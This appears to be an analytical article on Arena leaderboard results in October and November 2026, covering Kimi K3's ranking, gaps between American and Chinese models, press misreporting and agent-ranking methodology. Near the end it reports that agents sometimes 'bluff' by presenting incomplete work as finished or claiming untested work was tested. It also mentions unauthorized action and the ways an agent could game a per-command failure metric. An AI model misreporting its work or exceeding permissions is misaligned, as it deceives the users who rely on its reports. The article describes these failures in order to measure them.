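Kimi's interval in coding runs from 1533 to 1547, and first-place Argon's starts at 1545. Because the two overlap, the interval test does not separate Kimi from Argon or from any of the models ranked between them. Under Arena's rule for rank spreads, Kimi could be anywhere from first to about 27th.

The difference test can tell more of these models apart:

| Compared with | Gap | Margin of the gap | Result |
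|---|---|---|---|
| Argon (1st) | 22 | √(17² + 7²) = 18.4 | Kimi behind |
| Fable 5, high (2nd) | 11 | √(7² + 7²) = 9.9 | Kimi behind |
| Opus 4.7, high (3rd) | 10 | √(6² + 7²) = 9.2 | Kimi behind |
| Opus 4.6, high (4th) | 10 | √(6² + 7²) = 9.2 | Kimi behind |
| Opus 5.5, high (5th) | 10 | √(16² + 7²) = 17.5 | tied |
| Opus 4.6 (6th) | 8 | √(5² + 7²) = 8.6 | tied |
| Opus 4.7 (7th) | 6 | √(6² + 7²) = 9.2 | tied |
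| GPT-6.1 Sol (8th) | 5 | √(20² + 7²) = 21.2 | tied |
| GPT-6 Astra (9th) | 2 | √(12² + 7²) = 13.9 | tied |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (26th) | 12 | √(11² + 7²) = 13.0 | tied |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (27th) | 15 | √(8² + 7²) = 10.6 | Kimi ahead |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (29th) | 16 | √(8² + 7²) = 10.6 | Kimi ahead |

Kimi K3 Max trails the first four models, is level with the next five, and can't be distinguished from DeepSeek's model sixteen places below it.

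Several of these results depend on rounding. The published scores and margins are whole numbers, so a gap of 10 points could be anything from 9 to 11, and a margin of 9.2 could be anything from about 8.5 to 9.9. Kimi's deficits to Fable 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 with reasoning could therefore be inside or outside the margin. So could the gaps in two of the ties, those with the plain version of Opus 4.6 and with DeepSeek's model. Among the models ahead of Kimi, only Argon is clearly beyond the margin regardless of rounding.

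Kimi is the only one of the ten models listed directly below Argon that Argon is measurably ahead of. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored a point less than Kimi, but its margin of ±18 is too wide for Argon to be measurably ahead of it. Kimi does worse in this comparison only because Arena has measured its score more precisely. Two models can tie in these tables because they are about equally good, but often they tie just because one of them has few votes.

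These ranking differences don't matter much for someone choosing a model, because Argon should win about 53 of every 100 coding battles against Kimi, and each of the three Claude models just behind Argon should win about 51.

### The front-end ranking

In the front-end ranking, the gaps are large enough to matter. These are the first six models in week 42, again from NetEase's copy:

| Place | Model | Company | Score | Votes |
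|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | claude-opus-5.5-max | Anthropic | 1813 ±15 | 2,294 |
| 2 | gpt-6-astra-max | OpenAI | 1786 ±11 | 5,189 |
| 3 | claude-sonnet-5.5-xhigh | Anthropic | 1774 ±15 | 2,323 |
| 4 | gpt-6.1-sol-max | OpenAI | 1755 ±15 | 2,102 |
| 5 | claude-fable-5.1-max | Anthropic | 1744 ±9 | 6,663 |
| 6 | claude-sonnet-5.5-high | Anthropic | 1715 ±11 | 3,984 |

The Chinese models start at tenth place. The last column shows how often Opus 5.5 should beat each of them:

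| Place | Model | Company | Score | Wins for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | qwen3.8-max-0902 | Alibaba | 1674 | 69% |
| 11 | qwen3.8-max | Alibaba | 1672 | 69% |
| 14 | kimi-k3-max | Moonshot | 1654 | 71% |
| 16 | mimo-v2.6-flash | Xiaomi | 1637 | 73% |
| 17 | qwen3.8-flash-next | Alibaba | 1633 | 74% |
| 18 | hy4-preview | Tencent | 1632 | 74% |
| 19 | mimo-v2.6-pro | Xiaomi | 1629 | 74% |
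| 22 | glm-5.3-max | Z.ai | 1622 | 75% |

Kimi had been first in the front-end ranking in July. *Kimi K3登顶前端开发榜 AI大模型竞争转向场景落地* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, put its score at 1679 on 28 July, 48 points ahead of second place. Arena also splits the ranking by kind of website. Kimi was first in six of the seven groups, including marketing and data analysis, and second in games, according to Daily News' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (Max) Tops Frontend Code Arena Benchmark* (2026). Front-end work suits K3 because Moonshot AI trained it to look at screenshots of what it has built and revise the code.

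The lead lasted about two weeks. Arena added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 27 July, and by 2 August it was ahead of Kimi by 1705 ±15 to 1676 ±12. Opus 5's interval began at 1690 and Kimi's ended at 1688, so Opus 5 was ahead even by the more cautious test, which requires that the intervals not overlap. IT Home called the 29-point gap very close and wrongly said it was within the error range.

In early September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 entered the ranking far above both, with 1797 and 1762 points, and Kimi was fifth. Arena added sixteen more models to the front-end ranking between 8 September and 18 October, according to its changelog, including the first, third, fourth and sixth in the October table.

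Newcomers explain only part of Kimi's fall to 14th place. Its own score also dropped by about 20 points between August and October, which let Alibaba's older Qwen 3.8 Max pass it. The scale itself seems to have been stable in the first weeks of this period, since Claude Fable 5 had 1630 points at the start of August and 1629 in September. Kimi had 1674 ±11 from 4,546 votes in early September and 1658 ±6 from 22,448 votes in mid-November. The newer votes alone would put Kimi at about 1654, so its July score was probably somewhat high by chance. Opus 5 also lost 17 points in its first weeks at the top.

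### Why the front-end scores are further apart

First and tenth place are 22 points apart in the coding ranking and 139 points apart in the front-end ranking. The leader should therefore beat the tenth model 53% of the time in coding and 69% of the time in front-end work. Treating ties differently could widen the gaps, but leaving ties out widened the lead in the overall ranking by only about a quarter, far less than the sixfold difference between the coding and front-end gaps.

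The larger gaps in the front-end ranking also make its models easier to tell apart. The difference test separates 12 of the 15 pairs among the top six models there, and none of the 15 in the coding ranking.

The tasks are probably the main reason. A question in the coding ranking might ask for a short function or an explanation of an error message. The leading models can all answer most such questions well, so the vote is often close to a coin toss between two good answers. Arena (2026) describes the tasks in Code Arena as requiring several steps of reasoning and the use of tools. Small differences in reliability can add up over many steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, the difference is hard to notice on a single step, but over 30 steps the first would get everything right 74% of the time and the second 55%.

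Front-end battles are also easier to judge because Arena displays the finished page, and voters can tell within seconds if a button doesn't work or the layout is ugly. In text battles, they have to read the code or run it themselves to find a mistake. When voters agree about which answer is better, the scores move apart, so a large gap means that voters consistently chose one model, whether it was much better or only a little better.

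Style control may add to the difference, since Arena applies it to the text rankings but not to front-end battles, where a page's appearance is part of the task.

Reasoning also makes more difference in the front-end ranking, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 59 points higher on the "xhigh" setting than on "high". In the coding ranking, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 score only 2 and 4 points higher with reasoning than without, well within the margins of error. Since reasoning hardly helps there, most of the coding questions are probably too easy to show what the best models can do. This affects Kimi in particular because Moonshot built it for long coding projects, which the coding ranking tests poorly. Kimi's tenth place there mainly shows that it is good at questions many other models also answer well.

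### A steady score and a falling rank

Kimi's overall score has hardly changed since the summer, but its place has fallen. It had 1485 points at the start of August, 1489 in early September (12th place), 1488 in week 42 (16th), 1487 in IT Home's edition for 9 to 15 November (20th), and 1488 a week later (22nd).

Kimi lost ten places, mostly because new models ranked above it. At least eight models that were not yet in the ranking in early September stood above Kimi in November: Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen, Meta's Muse Wonder and Muse Spark 1.3, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

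The arrival of stronger models shouldn't lower Kimi's score, because the fit accounts for the strength of its opponents. Kimi's gap to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, has barely changed. Claude led by 16 points in September and October and by 15 in late November. Voters seem to find Kimi as good as before, but it now has more competition.

The models around Kimi are also close together. In the edition for 16 to 22 November, tenth place had 1501 points, Kimi in 22nd had 1488 and the model in 30th had 1482. In this part of the ranking, one point makes a difference of roughly one place. Kimi ranked one place lower because Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 1490, a 2-point lead too small to notice in use.

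IT Home's text for that week describes Kimi as moving up one place, but its table shows a drop of two. The table is right, because Kimi was 20th the week before.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came too late for week 42. Arena added it to the front-end ranking on 23 October and to the agent ranking a day later. At $2 for input and $10 for output, it costs a third less per token than K3. IT Home's two November editions give these results for the pair:

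| Ranking and dates | K3.1 Pro | K3 | Gap | Margin of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 9 to 15 November | 24th, 1485 ±10 | 20th, 1487 ±4 | −2 | 11 |
| Overall, 16 to 22 November | 29th, 1482 ±8 | 22nd, 1488 ±4 | −6 | 9 |
| Front-end, 9 to 15 November | 12th, 1687 ±10 | 19th, 1658 ±6 | +29 | 12 |
| Front-end, 16 to 22 November | 17th, 1683 ±9 | 22nd, 1659 ±6 | +24 | 11 |

K3.1 Pro is clearly better than K3 at building web pages and would win about 54% of their front-end battles. The two are tied in ordinary conversation. IT Home named K3.1 Pro the highest-ranked Chinese model in the overall ranking for 9 to 15 November, but its own list had K3 four places higher. Neither edition included a coding ranking, so K3.1 Pro has no coding score to compare with K3's tenth place. K3.1 Pro was 20th and then 24th in the agent ranking.

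Moonshot improved in front-end work but didn't get much closer to the top. Claude Fable 5.2 led that ranking in mid-November with 1838 points and should beat K3.1 Pro about 70% of the time, compared with an expected 71% for Opus 5.5 against K3 in October.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

K3's first weeks on Arena led to some broad conclusions. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* cited the front-end ranking and reported that the model had "all but erased the United States' lead in the AI race". According to a brokerage report quoted by 中财网, K3's lead showed that Chinese models had moved from catching up in size to competing in real applications, and software shares had room to rise. IT Home wrote in early August that the gap with the best foreign models was still shrinking.

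IT Home's own figures can test this. The table shows how many points the best Chinese model was behind first place, which an American model held in every case but one:

| Dates | Overall | Coding | Front-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 July | 30 | – | – |
| 13 to 19 July | 21 | 24 | Kimi first |
| 27 July to 2 August | 13 | 22 | 29 |
| 31 August to 6 September | 18 | 10 | 111 |
| 12 to 18 October | 37 | 22 | 139 |
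| 9 to 15 November | 39 | – | 151 |
| 16 to 22 November | 39 | – | 73 |

Axios had a point about front-end work in July, but it generalized from the only ranking that a Chinese model led. Kimi was ninth overall and tenth in coding that same week. The overall gap narrowed over the summer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The gap was smallest in early August, at 13 points, when Qwen 3.8 Max had a score of 1496 from 3,327 votes. Five weeks later, its score was down to 1480. The gap fell from 30 points in July to 18 in September, but the margin of error on that change is about 15 points, so it could be chance.

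The lead reopened in the autumn. In the overall ranking, it grew by 19 points between early September and week 42. The margin of error is about 12 points, so the change is probably real. The lead also clearly grew in the front-end ranking.

Coding is the exception. The American lead there was 36 points on 14 May, when Arena (2026) scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 1563 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 at 1527. In September, Kimi was 10 points behind first place, within the 11-point margin of error, so the two were tied. The gap grew to 22 points in October, but that figure depends on Argon's score, which is based on 1,233 votes, and Kimi was only 11 points behind the second-place model. The coding ranking therefore does not show whether the American lead has grown since September, and it may be unable to if most of its questions are too easy for the best models.

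Even the reopened gap in the overall ranking is small in practice, since a 37-point lead corresponds to a 55% win rate. Some of the cheaper Chinese models are also close to Argon for their price. GLM-5.3 Flash was 37 points behind Argon in coding, and its output tokens cost $0.20 per million, a fiftieth of Argon's introductory price. A buyer might reasonably care more about that price difference than about which model ranks first.

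People disagree about how Chinese companies have kept up. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks Kimi is too good for such copying to explain its performance. Arena's votes can't settle the dispute, but they are some evidence for Ball's view. K3 beat the best Claude model of the time by 48 points in the front-end ranking, which a model that only imitated Claude would be unlikely to do.

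The front-end gap halved in one week in November, when Alibaba's Qwen4 Max entered in ninth place with 1751 points. Such gaps jump whenever either side releases a model, so anyone can find a week that shows China catching up or falling behind. The time Chinese models take to match an American model is more informative. Qwen4 Max tied with GPT-6 Astra, which Arena had added to the front-end ranking eleven weeks earlier. K3.1 Pro entered in October at about the level of Claude Opus 5, which Arena had added just under thirteen weeks earlier, in July. By this measure, Chinese companies were about three months behind in front-end work in the autumn.

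Chinese models were further behind in ordinary conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 was already in the overall ranking in April. In late November, its reasoning version was still 15 points ahead of Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, with a margin of error of only 5 points.

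## The three new entries, and a model missing from the table

IT Home counted three new models in week 42: Google's gemini-3.5-flash-medium, Xiaomi's mimo-v2.6-pro and Black Forest Labs' flux-2-flex. All three had already been on Arena for weeks or months. Meta's Muse Wonder was new, and by midweek it had passed Claude Opus 5.5 for second place overall, but it isn't in the table. The table's figures are a week old, which explains Muse Wonder's absence and some of the confusion over which models were new.

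### The three models

Gemini 3.5 Flash belongs to Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and "medium" is its reasoning setting. It was 30th overall with 1476 points. Gemini 4 Argon should win about 57 of 100 battles against it, and the later Gemini 3.8 Flash should win about 53.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro comes from Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker. It was 19th in the front-end ranking with 1629 points, 26th overall and 11th in coding. Its output tokens cost $0.87 per million, less than a tenth of Argon's introductory price. Xiaomi's even cheaper MiMo-V2.6-Flash was three places higher in the front-end ranking, but its 8-point lead is within its margin of error of ±10 points.

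Flux-2-flex makes images from written descriptions. IT Home's summary lists it without a rank or score. In February 2026 it was seventh in Arena's image ranking with 1158 ±4 points, according to a copy of the ranking in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*. A later Arena page has three Black Forest Labs models in 30th, 32nd and 34th place, with 1161, 1156 and 1153 points. Judging by the scores and vote counts, Flex is probably the one in 32nd place. If so, it fell 25 places while its score dropped by only 2 points. Kimi K3 similarly fell in the overall ranking while its score held steady.

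Arena's changelog gives earlier dates for all three new entries. The table also includes Claude Haiku 5.5, which NetEase's copy describes as new but doesn't include in the opening count of three.

| Model | Where IT Home called it new | Arena's changelog |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash-medium | overall | text and front-end, 19 May 2026, as "gemini-3.5-flash" |
| mimo-v2.6-pro | front-end | front-end, 21 September 2026 |
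| flux-2-flex | summary only | images, 1 December 2025 |
| claude-haiku-5.5-high | front-end | agent, 14 October 2026; text, 22 October |

The changelog has gaps. For example, it has no text entry for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has a score in the overall ranking. A missing entry is therefore only weak evidence that a model wasn't on the leaderboard, though a dated entry is good evidence that it was there by that date.

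### What "new" could mean

A name change explains part of the Gemini case. AITNT's *data analytics*, a copy of an Arena code ranking that seems to date from June, lists the model as "gemini-3.5-flash", as does the changelog. Arena has since added reasoning settings to other models' names. For example, IT Home's early September edition lists "claude-fable-5", which had become "claude-fable-5-high" by October. The changelog doesn't mention this change.

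The vote count supports the same conclusion. An independent copy of Arena's ranking dated 15 October gives gemini-3.5-flash-medium about 47,000 votes. Over the 149 days since 19 May, that is 315 a day, close to Claude Opus 4.6's average of 340. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash, which collected votes faster than any other model in the overall top ten, would need about two months to reach 47,000. With that many votes, the score of 1476 has a margin of about ±4, which makes it one of the more precise scores on the list.

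Many of IT Home's new entries are in 29th or 30th place, which renaming doesn't explain. For week 41 (5 to 11 October), IT Home called gpt-5.5 new at 29th overall, gemini-3.5-flash-medium new at 30th overall, and claude-opus-4-5-20251101 new at 30th in coding, although Arena had listed that Claude model in November 2025. In late November, IT Home also called Claude Opus 4.8 new at 30th overall and MiMo-V2.6-Flash new at 30th in the front-end ranking.

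IT Home probably compares the first thirty rows from week to week and calls a model new when it wasn't among them the week before. Opus 4.8, for example, was 27th with 1482 points in IT Home's edition for 9 to 15 November. The following week, three newcomers entered above it, and IT Home reported that it had left the list. A week later it was back as a new entry, again with 1482 points. The same method would also explain gemini-3.5-flash-medium, and possibly flux-2-flex, which was close to 30th place in the image ranking.

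Arena may instead have removed some of these models and later put them back. Its rules allow this, but the changelog gives no sign of it for any of the three.

None of these explanations fits MiMo-V2.6-Pro. IT Home's week 41 edition already listed it under the same name, up five places to 19th in the front-end ranking with 1629 points. The week 42 edition gives the same place and score but describes this as the model's first appearance and its first time in the top 20.

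The mistake may have come from the agent ranking. Arena added Claude Haiku 5.5 to it on 14 October and MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 15 October, both during week 42, and IT Home may have reported these additions under the wrong ranking. However, Haiku may instead have had a front-end listing that wasn't recorded.

### Figures from the week before

MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score is one of many that did not change between the 12 October and 19 October editions. The two editions can be compared in 14 overall rows, 15 coding rows and the first six front-end rows, and the scores, margins and vote counts are the same in all 35. Arena's visitors vote every day, so at least some of the vote counts would have changed in a fresh copy.

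Arena had updated its ranking in the meantime. The independent copy of 15 October gives Claude Opus 5.5 about 8,300 votes, but both IT Home editions give 6,272, so IT Home must have reused its older figures. It published the week 41 edition at 16:18 on Monday 12 October, so the table for 12 to 18 October contains at most a few hours of that week's votes. The front-end figures are at least as recent as 7 October, when Arena added MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

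This is why IT Home described the top of the rankings as stable and marked Kimi K3 Max as holding tenth place in coding. It was comparing one set of figures with itself. The last real changes were in week 41, when Opus 5.5 rose from fourth to second overall and from twelfth to fifth in coding, while Kimi slipped from ninth to tenth in coding. Argon was already first overall in week 40, within five days of its listing.

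The tests of Argon's lead and Kimi's ties still hold despite the reused figures, but they describe the rankings around 11 October. The reuse also means that all 4,892 of Argon's overall votes came before Google's general release on 13 October, so the estimate of about 1519 from its later votes allows a fairly clean comparison of the periods before and after release.

### How Arena lists and retires models

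To qualify for a ranking, a model must normally have open weights, a public programming interface (API) or a public service such as the Gemini app. According to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of Arena's April policy, Arena adds the model to battles, collects at least 1,000 votes and usually more, and lists it once the score has settled. After testing begins, the developer can't withdraw a released model, even if the early results look bad.

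The wait is short for a popular model. Opus 5.5 collected a little over 300 votes a day in its first weeks, which would take it past 1,000 in about three days, and Arena listed it three days after its release.

The newer policy is somewhat stricter than April's. It limits the rankings to "first-party foundation models" and requires them to be available worldwide. The April version let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but the newer steps don't mention this option.

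A company can get a model listed before its full release if it meets several conditions:

- Visitors can use the model in Arena's ordinary one-model chat.
- The company publicly promises general access within two weeks of the score's publication.
- It confirms in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested.
- It keeps the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

Argon probably took this route. Arena listed it on 30 September and Google released it on 13 October, one day before the two-week limit.

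Arena labels an unreleased model's score preliminary until the official release. It also uses the label when votes come from anonymous testing before release, and keeps it until the model has enough fresh votes. Under these rules, Argon's 1525 points should have been preliminary when IT Home copied them. IT Home mentioned the label for Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September but not for Argon in October, so readers had no warning that the top score could still change.

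Arena removes a model from the rankings if its API closes within 30 days of launch, or if it was listed early and turns out to differ from the released version. A model listed early can return after a new evaluation.

Retirement is milder and only stops a model from appearing in battles. Arena may retire a model because it is no longer accessible, because a newer one in the same series has replaced it, or because several developers offer cheaper and strictly better ones. A retired model can apparently keep its place in the rankings. Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning was still tenth overall at the end of November, although its vote count had fallen from 65,192 in the week 42 table to 64,030, probably because Arena had stopped using it in battles and filtered out some old votes.

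### Muse Wonder and second place

Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, the same day IT Home published figures that it reused a week later. Arena added the model to its agent ranking on 14 October. Arena's changelog doesn't list Muse Wonder joining the text ranking. It does list muse-spark-1.3-max joining the text and front-end rankings on 13 October, but that model had already joined both in September, so the entry could be a mistake for Muse Wonder.

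The independent copy of 15 October lists Muse Wonder second overall at 1509 ±11, one point ahead of Opus 5.5. That margin corresponds to roughly 3,800 votes, which is a lot for a model introduced three days earlier. Many of those votes probably came from anonymous testing before release, and if so, this score was also preliminary.

Opus 5.5 was second in the figures IT Home had on 12 October, but third by the middle of the week that IT Home's table is supposed to cover. It dropped only because another model entered above it, and its own score was a point higher than in the table.

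The one-point gap between the two was also far too small to measure at that stage, because its margin of error was about ±14 points, based on the table's ±8 for Opus 5.5. On the votes alone, the odds that Muse Wonder was the stronger model were only about five to four.

Later votes favored Muse Wonder slightly:

| Date | Muse Wonder | Opus 5.5 | Gap | Margin of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | 1509 ±11 | 1508 | 1 | about 14 |
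| 9 to 15 November | 1511 | 1507 | 4 | not available |
| 23 to 29 November | 1512 ±6 | 1507 ±6 | 5 | 8.5 |

By the end of November, Muse Wonder had 17,102 votes, and the odds that it was the stronger model had risen to about seven to one. That was still below 95% confidence, so the two models remained tied by the difference test. They cost the same per token.

Argon still ranks first in October when Muse Wonder is added. Its score of 1525 ±9 is 16 points above Muse Wonder's first score, and the margin of error on that difference is 14 points. By late November the lead had fallen to 8 points with a margin of error of 7.8, which is too close to call because the published figures are rounded.

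Adding Muse Wonder to the October table would push the plain version of Claude Opus 4.7 out of the top ten. Anthropic would drop from seven places to six, and Meta would rise from one to two. Kimi K3 Max would be 17th overall.

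## The agent ranking and a change of scoring during the week

Arena added Meta's Muse Wonder to its agent ranking on 14 October, two days after changing how it calculates part of the score. An agent is a model that carries out a task with tools. It might search the web, write files and run commands for an hour before delivering a finished website. To rank agents, Arena gives each user a single agent instead of running battles and fitting a Bradley-Terry model. It records what happens and estimates how much better or worse things went than they would have with an average model.

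### How Arena assigns models and collects signals

Arena randomly picks the model for a user who opens Agent Mode and asks for a website. The model normally stays the same for the whole session, and Arena doesn't reveal its name even after the user gives feedback, according to Arena's help page (2026).

Assigning models at random makes the results comparable. If users picked their own models, those with the hardest jobs might choose the most expensive ones, which would then look worse than they are. With random assignment, every model gets about the same mix of easy and hard jobs, so a difference too large for chance should come from the model. The one exception is that Arena may switch to another model partway through a session if a response is likely to fail and break the session. Leaving such sessions out of the ranking would make models that fail often look better than they are.

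The June post that launched the ranking (Arena, 2026) describes one week of use. Users gave the agents 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code, 10.8% research and 10.6% planning. The agents used at least one tool in 75.6% of sessions and ran commands in 41.1%.

Arena extracts several signals from these sessions. The current ranking uses four:

| Signal | What counts in a model's favor |
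|---|---|
| Task Completion | the user's last click on a task is an approval |
| Praise vs Complaint | the user's messages contain more praise than complaint |
| Steerability | the model needs few corrections and acts on those it gets |
| Bash Reliability | few commands fail through the model's own mistakes |

Bash is a program that an agent uses to run commands on a computer. The June version had a fifth signal, which penalized calls to tools that don't exist. Arena's 18 November list no longer includes it.

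### What a score of +12% means

For each signal, Arena estimates the effect of using one model instead of a model drawn evenly from the whole list. When only the model varies, the calculation comes down to this:

$$\text{effect of model } k = \bar{Y}_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bar{Y}_j$$

Here $\bar{Y}_k$ is the average outcome in model $k$'s sessions and $K$ is the number of models. Recent sessions count more than old ones, so the ranking follows changes in the models and in what people ask for. Arena calculates the effects separately for each signal, then averages them with equal weights and calls the result "net improvement".

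Suppose there are only three models, and these are their success rates in percent:

| Signal | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Completion | 70 | 62 | 48 | 60 | +10 |
| Praise vs Complaint | 65 | 40 | 30 | 45 | +20 |
| Steerability | 92 | 78 | 70 | 80 | +12 |
| Bash Reliability | 96 | 91 | 83 | 90 | +6 |

A's four effects average +12, so its score is +12%. The same calculation gives B −1% and C −11%. A completes 10 percentage points more tasks than average, but a different mix of effects could produce the same score, so +12% doesn't mean that a model completes 12% more tasks. Among real models, Claude Opus 5 at its "high" setting scored about the same as A, leading the 13 August ranking with +12.19% (Arena, 2026).

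The three scores add up to zero because each measures distance from the group's own average. If a fourth model exactly as good as A joined, the average would rise by 3 points and A would fall to +9%, even though A hadn't changed. The effect is much smaller on the real list of about 69 models, where even a newcomer at +30% would lower the others by less than half a point.

Equal weights also don't give the signals equal influence. In the example, the models differ most in praise, which accounts for 5 of A's 12 points. For the real ranking, IT Home's edition for 9 to 15 November gives Claude Fable 5.2 an effect of 74% for praise and 33% for steerability, against 41% and 18% for Claude Opus 5.5. If Arena was still averaging five signals then, praise accounts for almost 7 of the 11 points between the two models.

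That 74% is odd because, even if praise outnumbered complaints in every one of Fable 5.2's tasks, a lead of 74 percentage points would mean the average model managed this in only 26% of tasks. Few users may praise anything, or Arena may use a wider scale for this signal, such as −1 for complaint and +1 for praise. The order of the models is therefore easier to interpret than the size of the percentages.

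### From Bash Recovery to Bash Reliability

Until 12 October, the command-line signal was called Bash Recovery. It counted the turns between a command that failed through the model's own fault and the next command that worked. Fewer turns gave a better score, and giving up brought an extra penalty.

Arena's changelog describes two problems with the scoring. A session with no failed commands earned no credit because there was nothing to recover from. Any successful command also counted as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the failure. For example, an agent could break a program, list the files in a folder, and get credit for a recovery while the program was still broken.

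The new Bash Reliability score counts failures per command. Two invented models, each running 200 commands, show how the change can reverse their order:

| | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes | 2 | 30 |
| Commands needed to recover from each | 3 | 1 |
| Failed commands in total | 6 | 30 |
| Old score: average turns to recover | 3 | 1 |
| New score: failures per command | 3% | 15% |

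Careful rarely makes a mistake, but each one takes three more commands to fix. The first two of those also fail, which makes six failures altogether. Hasty makes a mistake about every seventh command and fixes it immediately. The old score ranked Hasty first, and the new one ranks Careful first. Most people would prefer Careful, especially if some mistakes could delete something.

Counting per command also has a weakness, because the result depends on how an agent divides its work. Suppose two agents make the same single mistake in the same ten steps. The agent that runs each step as a separate command has a failure rate of 10%, while the one that puts all ten steps in one script has a rate of 100%. Arena's judge considers whether the agent repaired an error within the same command, which may reduce this effect, but an agent can still lower its failure rate by running many trivial commands.

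Arena also changed how it decides that a command has failed. Commands normally return a number when they end, with zero meaning success, but a search that correctly finds nothing can return an error number, and so can a test that correctly exposes a bug. When an agent chains commands with pipes, the shell usually reports only the last one's result, which can hide an earlier error. Arena's old rules made all these kinds of mistakes. A language model now assesses each command's purpose, its outcome and the cause of any error. People couldn't do this by hand at June's volume of about 936,000 commands a week.

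Many models moved as a result, according to the changelog. If the figures that IT Home reused for week 42 included agent scores, those scores almost certainly followed the old method, because IT Home first published the figures just after 1 a.m. California time on 12 October.

### The earlier change to steerability

Arena had fixed a similar fault in the steerability signal on 30 September. The old version measured only what happened after a user corrected the model. Suppose users correct one model in 5 of 100 turns and it fixes 3 of the mistakes, while they correct another in 40 of 100 turns and it fixes 32. The old score would be 60% for the first and 80% for the second, although users had to correct the second eight times as often.

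The new version covers every turn that Arena can judge, so getting something right the first time counts. If Arena simply counted turns without a correction, the first model would score 95% and the second 60%. Arena's actual score also penalizes repeated corrections more heavily than a single correction that the model acts on immediately.

Both changes reward avoiding mistakes over repairing them. Arena noted that the newest leading models need fewer corrections than others, so some of them may have gained from the new scoring without behaving any differently. August's scores aren't comparable with those from after 12 October. The help page of 18 November could also mislead readers, because it uses the name "Bash Reliability" but still explains it as the number of retries after a failure.

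### Results around week 42

杨's reprint of the week 42 report mentions the agent ranking's percentages in a note but has no agent table. The nearest results are in Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*. They use the new scoring and include a DeepSeek model that Arena added on 19 October, the day after the week ended.

| Model | Company | Score | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
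| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | Anthropic | +20.35% | $6.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | OpenAI | +15.15% | $4.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | OpenAI | +13.72% | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) | DeepSeek | +5.13% | $0.19 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | +3.74% | $0.12 |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | OpenAI | +2.86% | $0.08 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | +2.54% | $0.06 |
| GPT-6 Luna (Medium) | OpenAI | −1.04% | $0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna (Low) | OpenAI | −4.80% | $0.01 |

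The list contains only models that no other model beats on score for the same cost or less, so these aren't the first nine places. The highest scorer always belongs on such a list, so Opus 5.5 was almost certainly first. Gemini 4 Argon, the leader in the overall ranking, had been in the agent ranking since 30 September but isn't on the list, probably because another model scored higher for the same cost or less.

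Price matters much more for agent tasks than for conversation, where the median task costs a few cents. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.6 points lower than Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost. More reasoning doesn't always raise the score. In August, Claude Opus 5 cost $1.78 per task at "high" and $3.31 at "max", but scored slightly lower at "max". The costs also depend on Arena's particular set of tools. In a separate study of 21 combinations of coding models and the software around them, Arena found that the software could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

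IT Home's November editions show what happened next:

| Model | About 20 October | 9 to 15 November | 16 to 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | – | 30.48% ±3.07 | 27.44% ±3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 20.35% | 19.51% ±2.04 | 19.12% |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | – | 5.75% | 6.09% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | – | 4.83% | 3.92% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 3.74% | – | 1.05% |

Fable 5.2 was clearly ahead in its first week, leading by 11 points with a margin of error of only 3.7. Over the month, Opus 5.5 fell by 1.2 points and MiMo by 2.7. The arrival of strong new models would lower both by the same amount, so it can't explain all of MiMo's fall.

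IT Home seems to have misread the columns for individual signals. It reported a "task confirmation success rate" of 19.02% for Gemini 4 Neon and 8.87% for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Qwen4-Max ranked 18th, which is unlikely for an agent that completed only 9% of its tasks. The figures are almost certainly effects relative to the average, so Qwen4-Max did about 9 points better than average. IT Home also wrongly described Neon's 19.02% as slightly higher than Fable 5.2's 22.91%.

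In November, Arena replaced the percentages with index points. These look like Arena scores but don't come from battles, so the two aren't comparable. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the programming part of the agent ranking, ranked Fable 5.2 first on 22 November with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1,346 and Fable 5.2 had 1,338. Fable's overall lead therefore comes from the other three signals. Fable's median coding task took an hour and cost $33.11, four times as much as Sonnet's.

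### The Alignment Index

The reliability of a user's approval depends on how carefully the user checks the work. An agent that says it has run all the tests may get a click and some praise even if it ran none of them, and the signals in the main ranking would count this as a success. In June, Arena had already found that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as finished when they could have pointed out the gap, which it called "bluffing".

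The Arena Alignment Index, launched on 8 October, looks for such failures directly. It uses real agent sessions and measures three things:

- Unauthorized action means going beyond what the user asked for or permitted.
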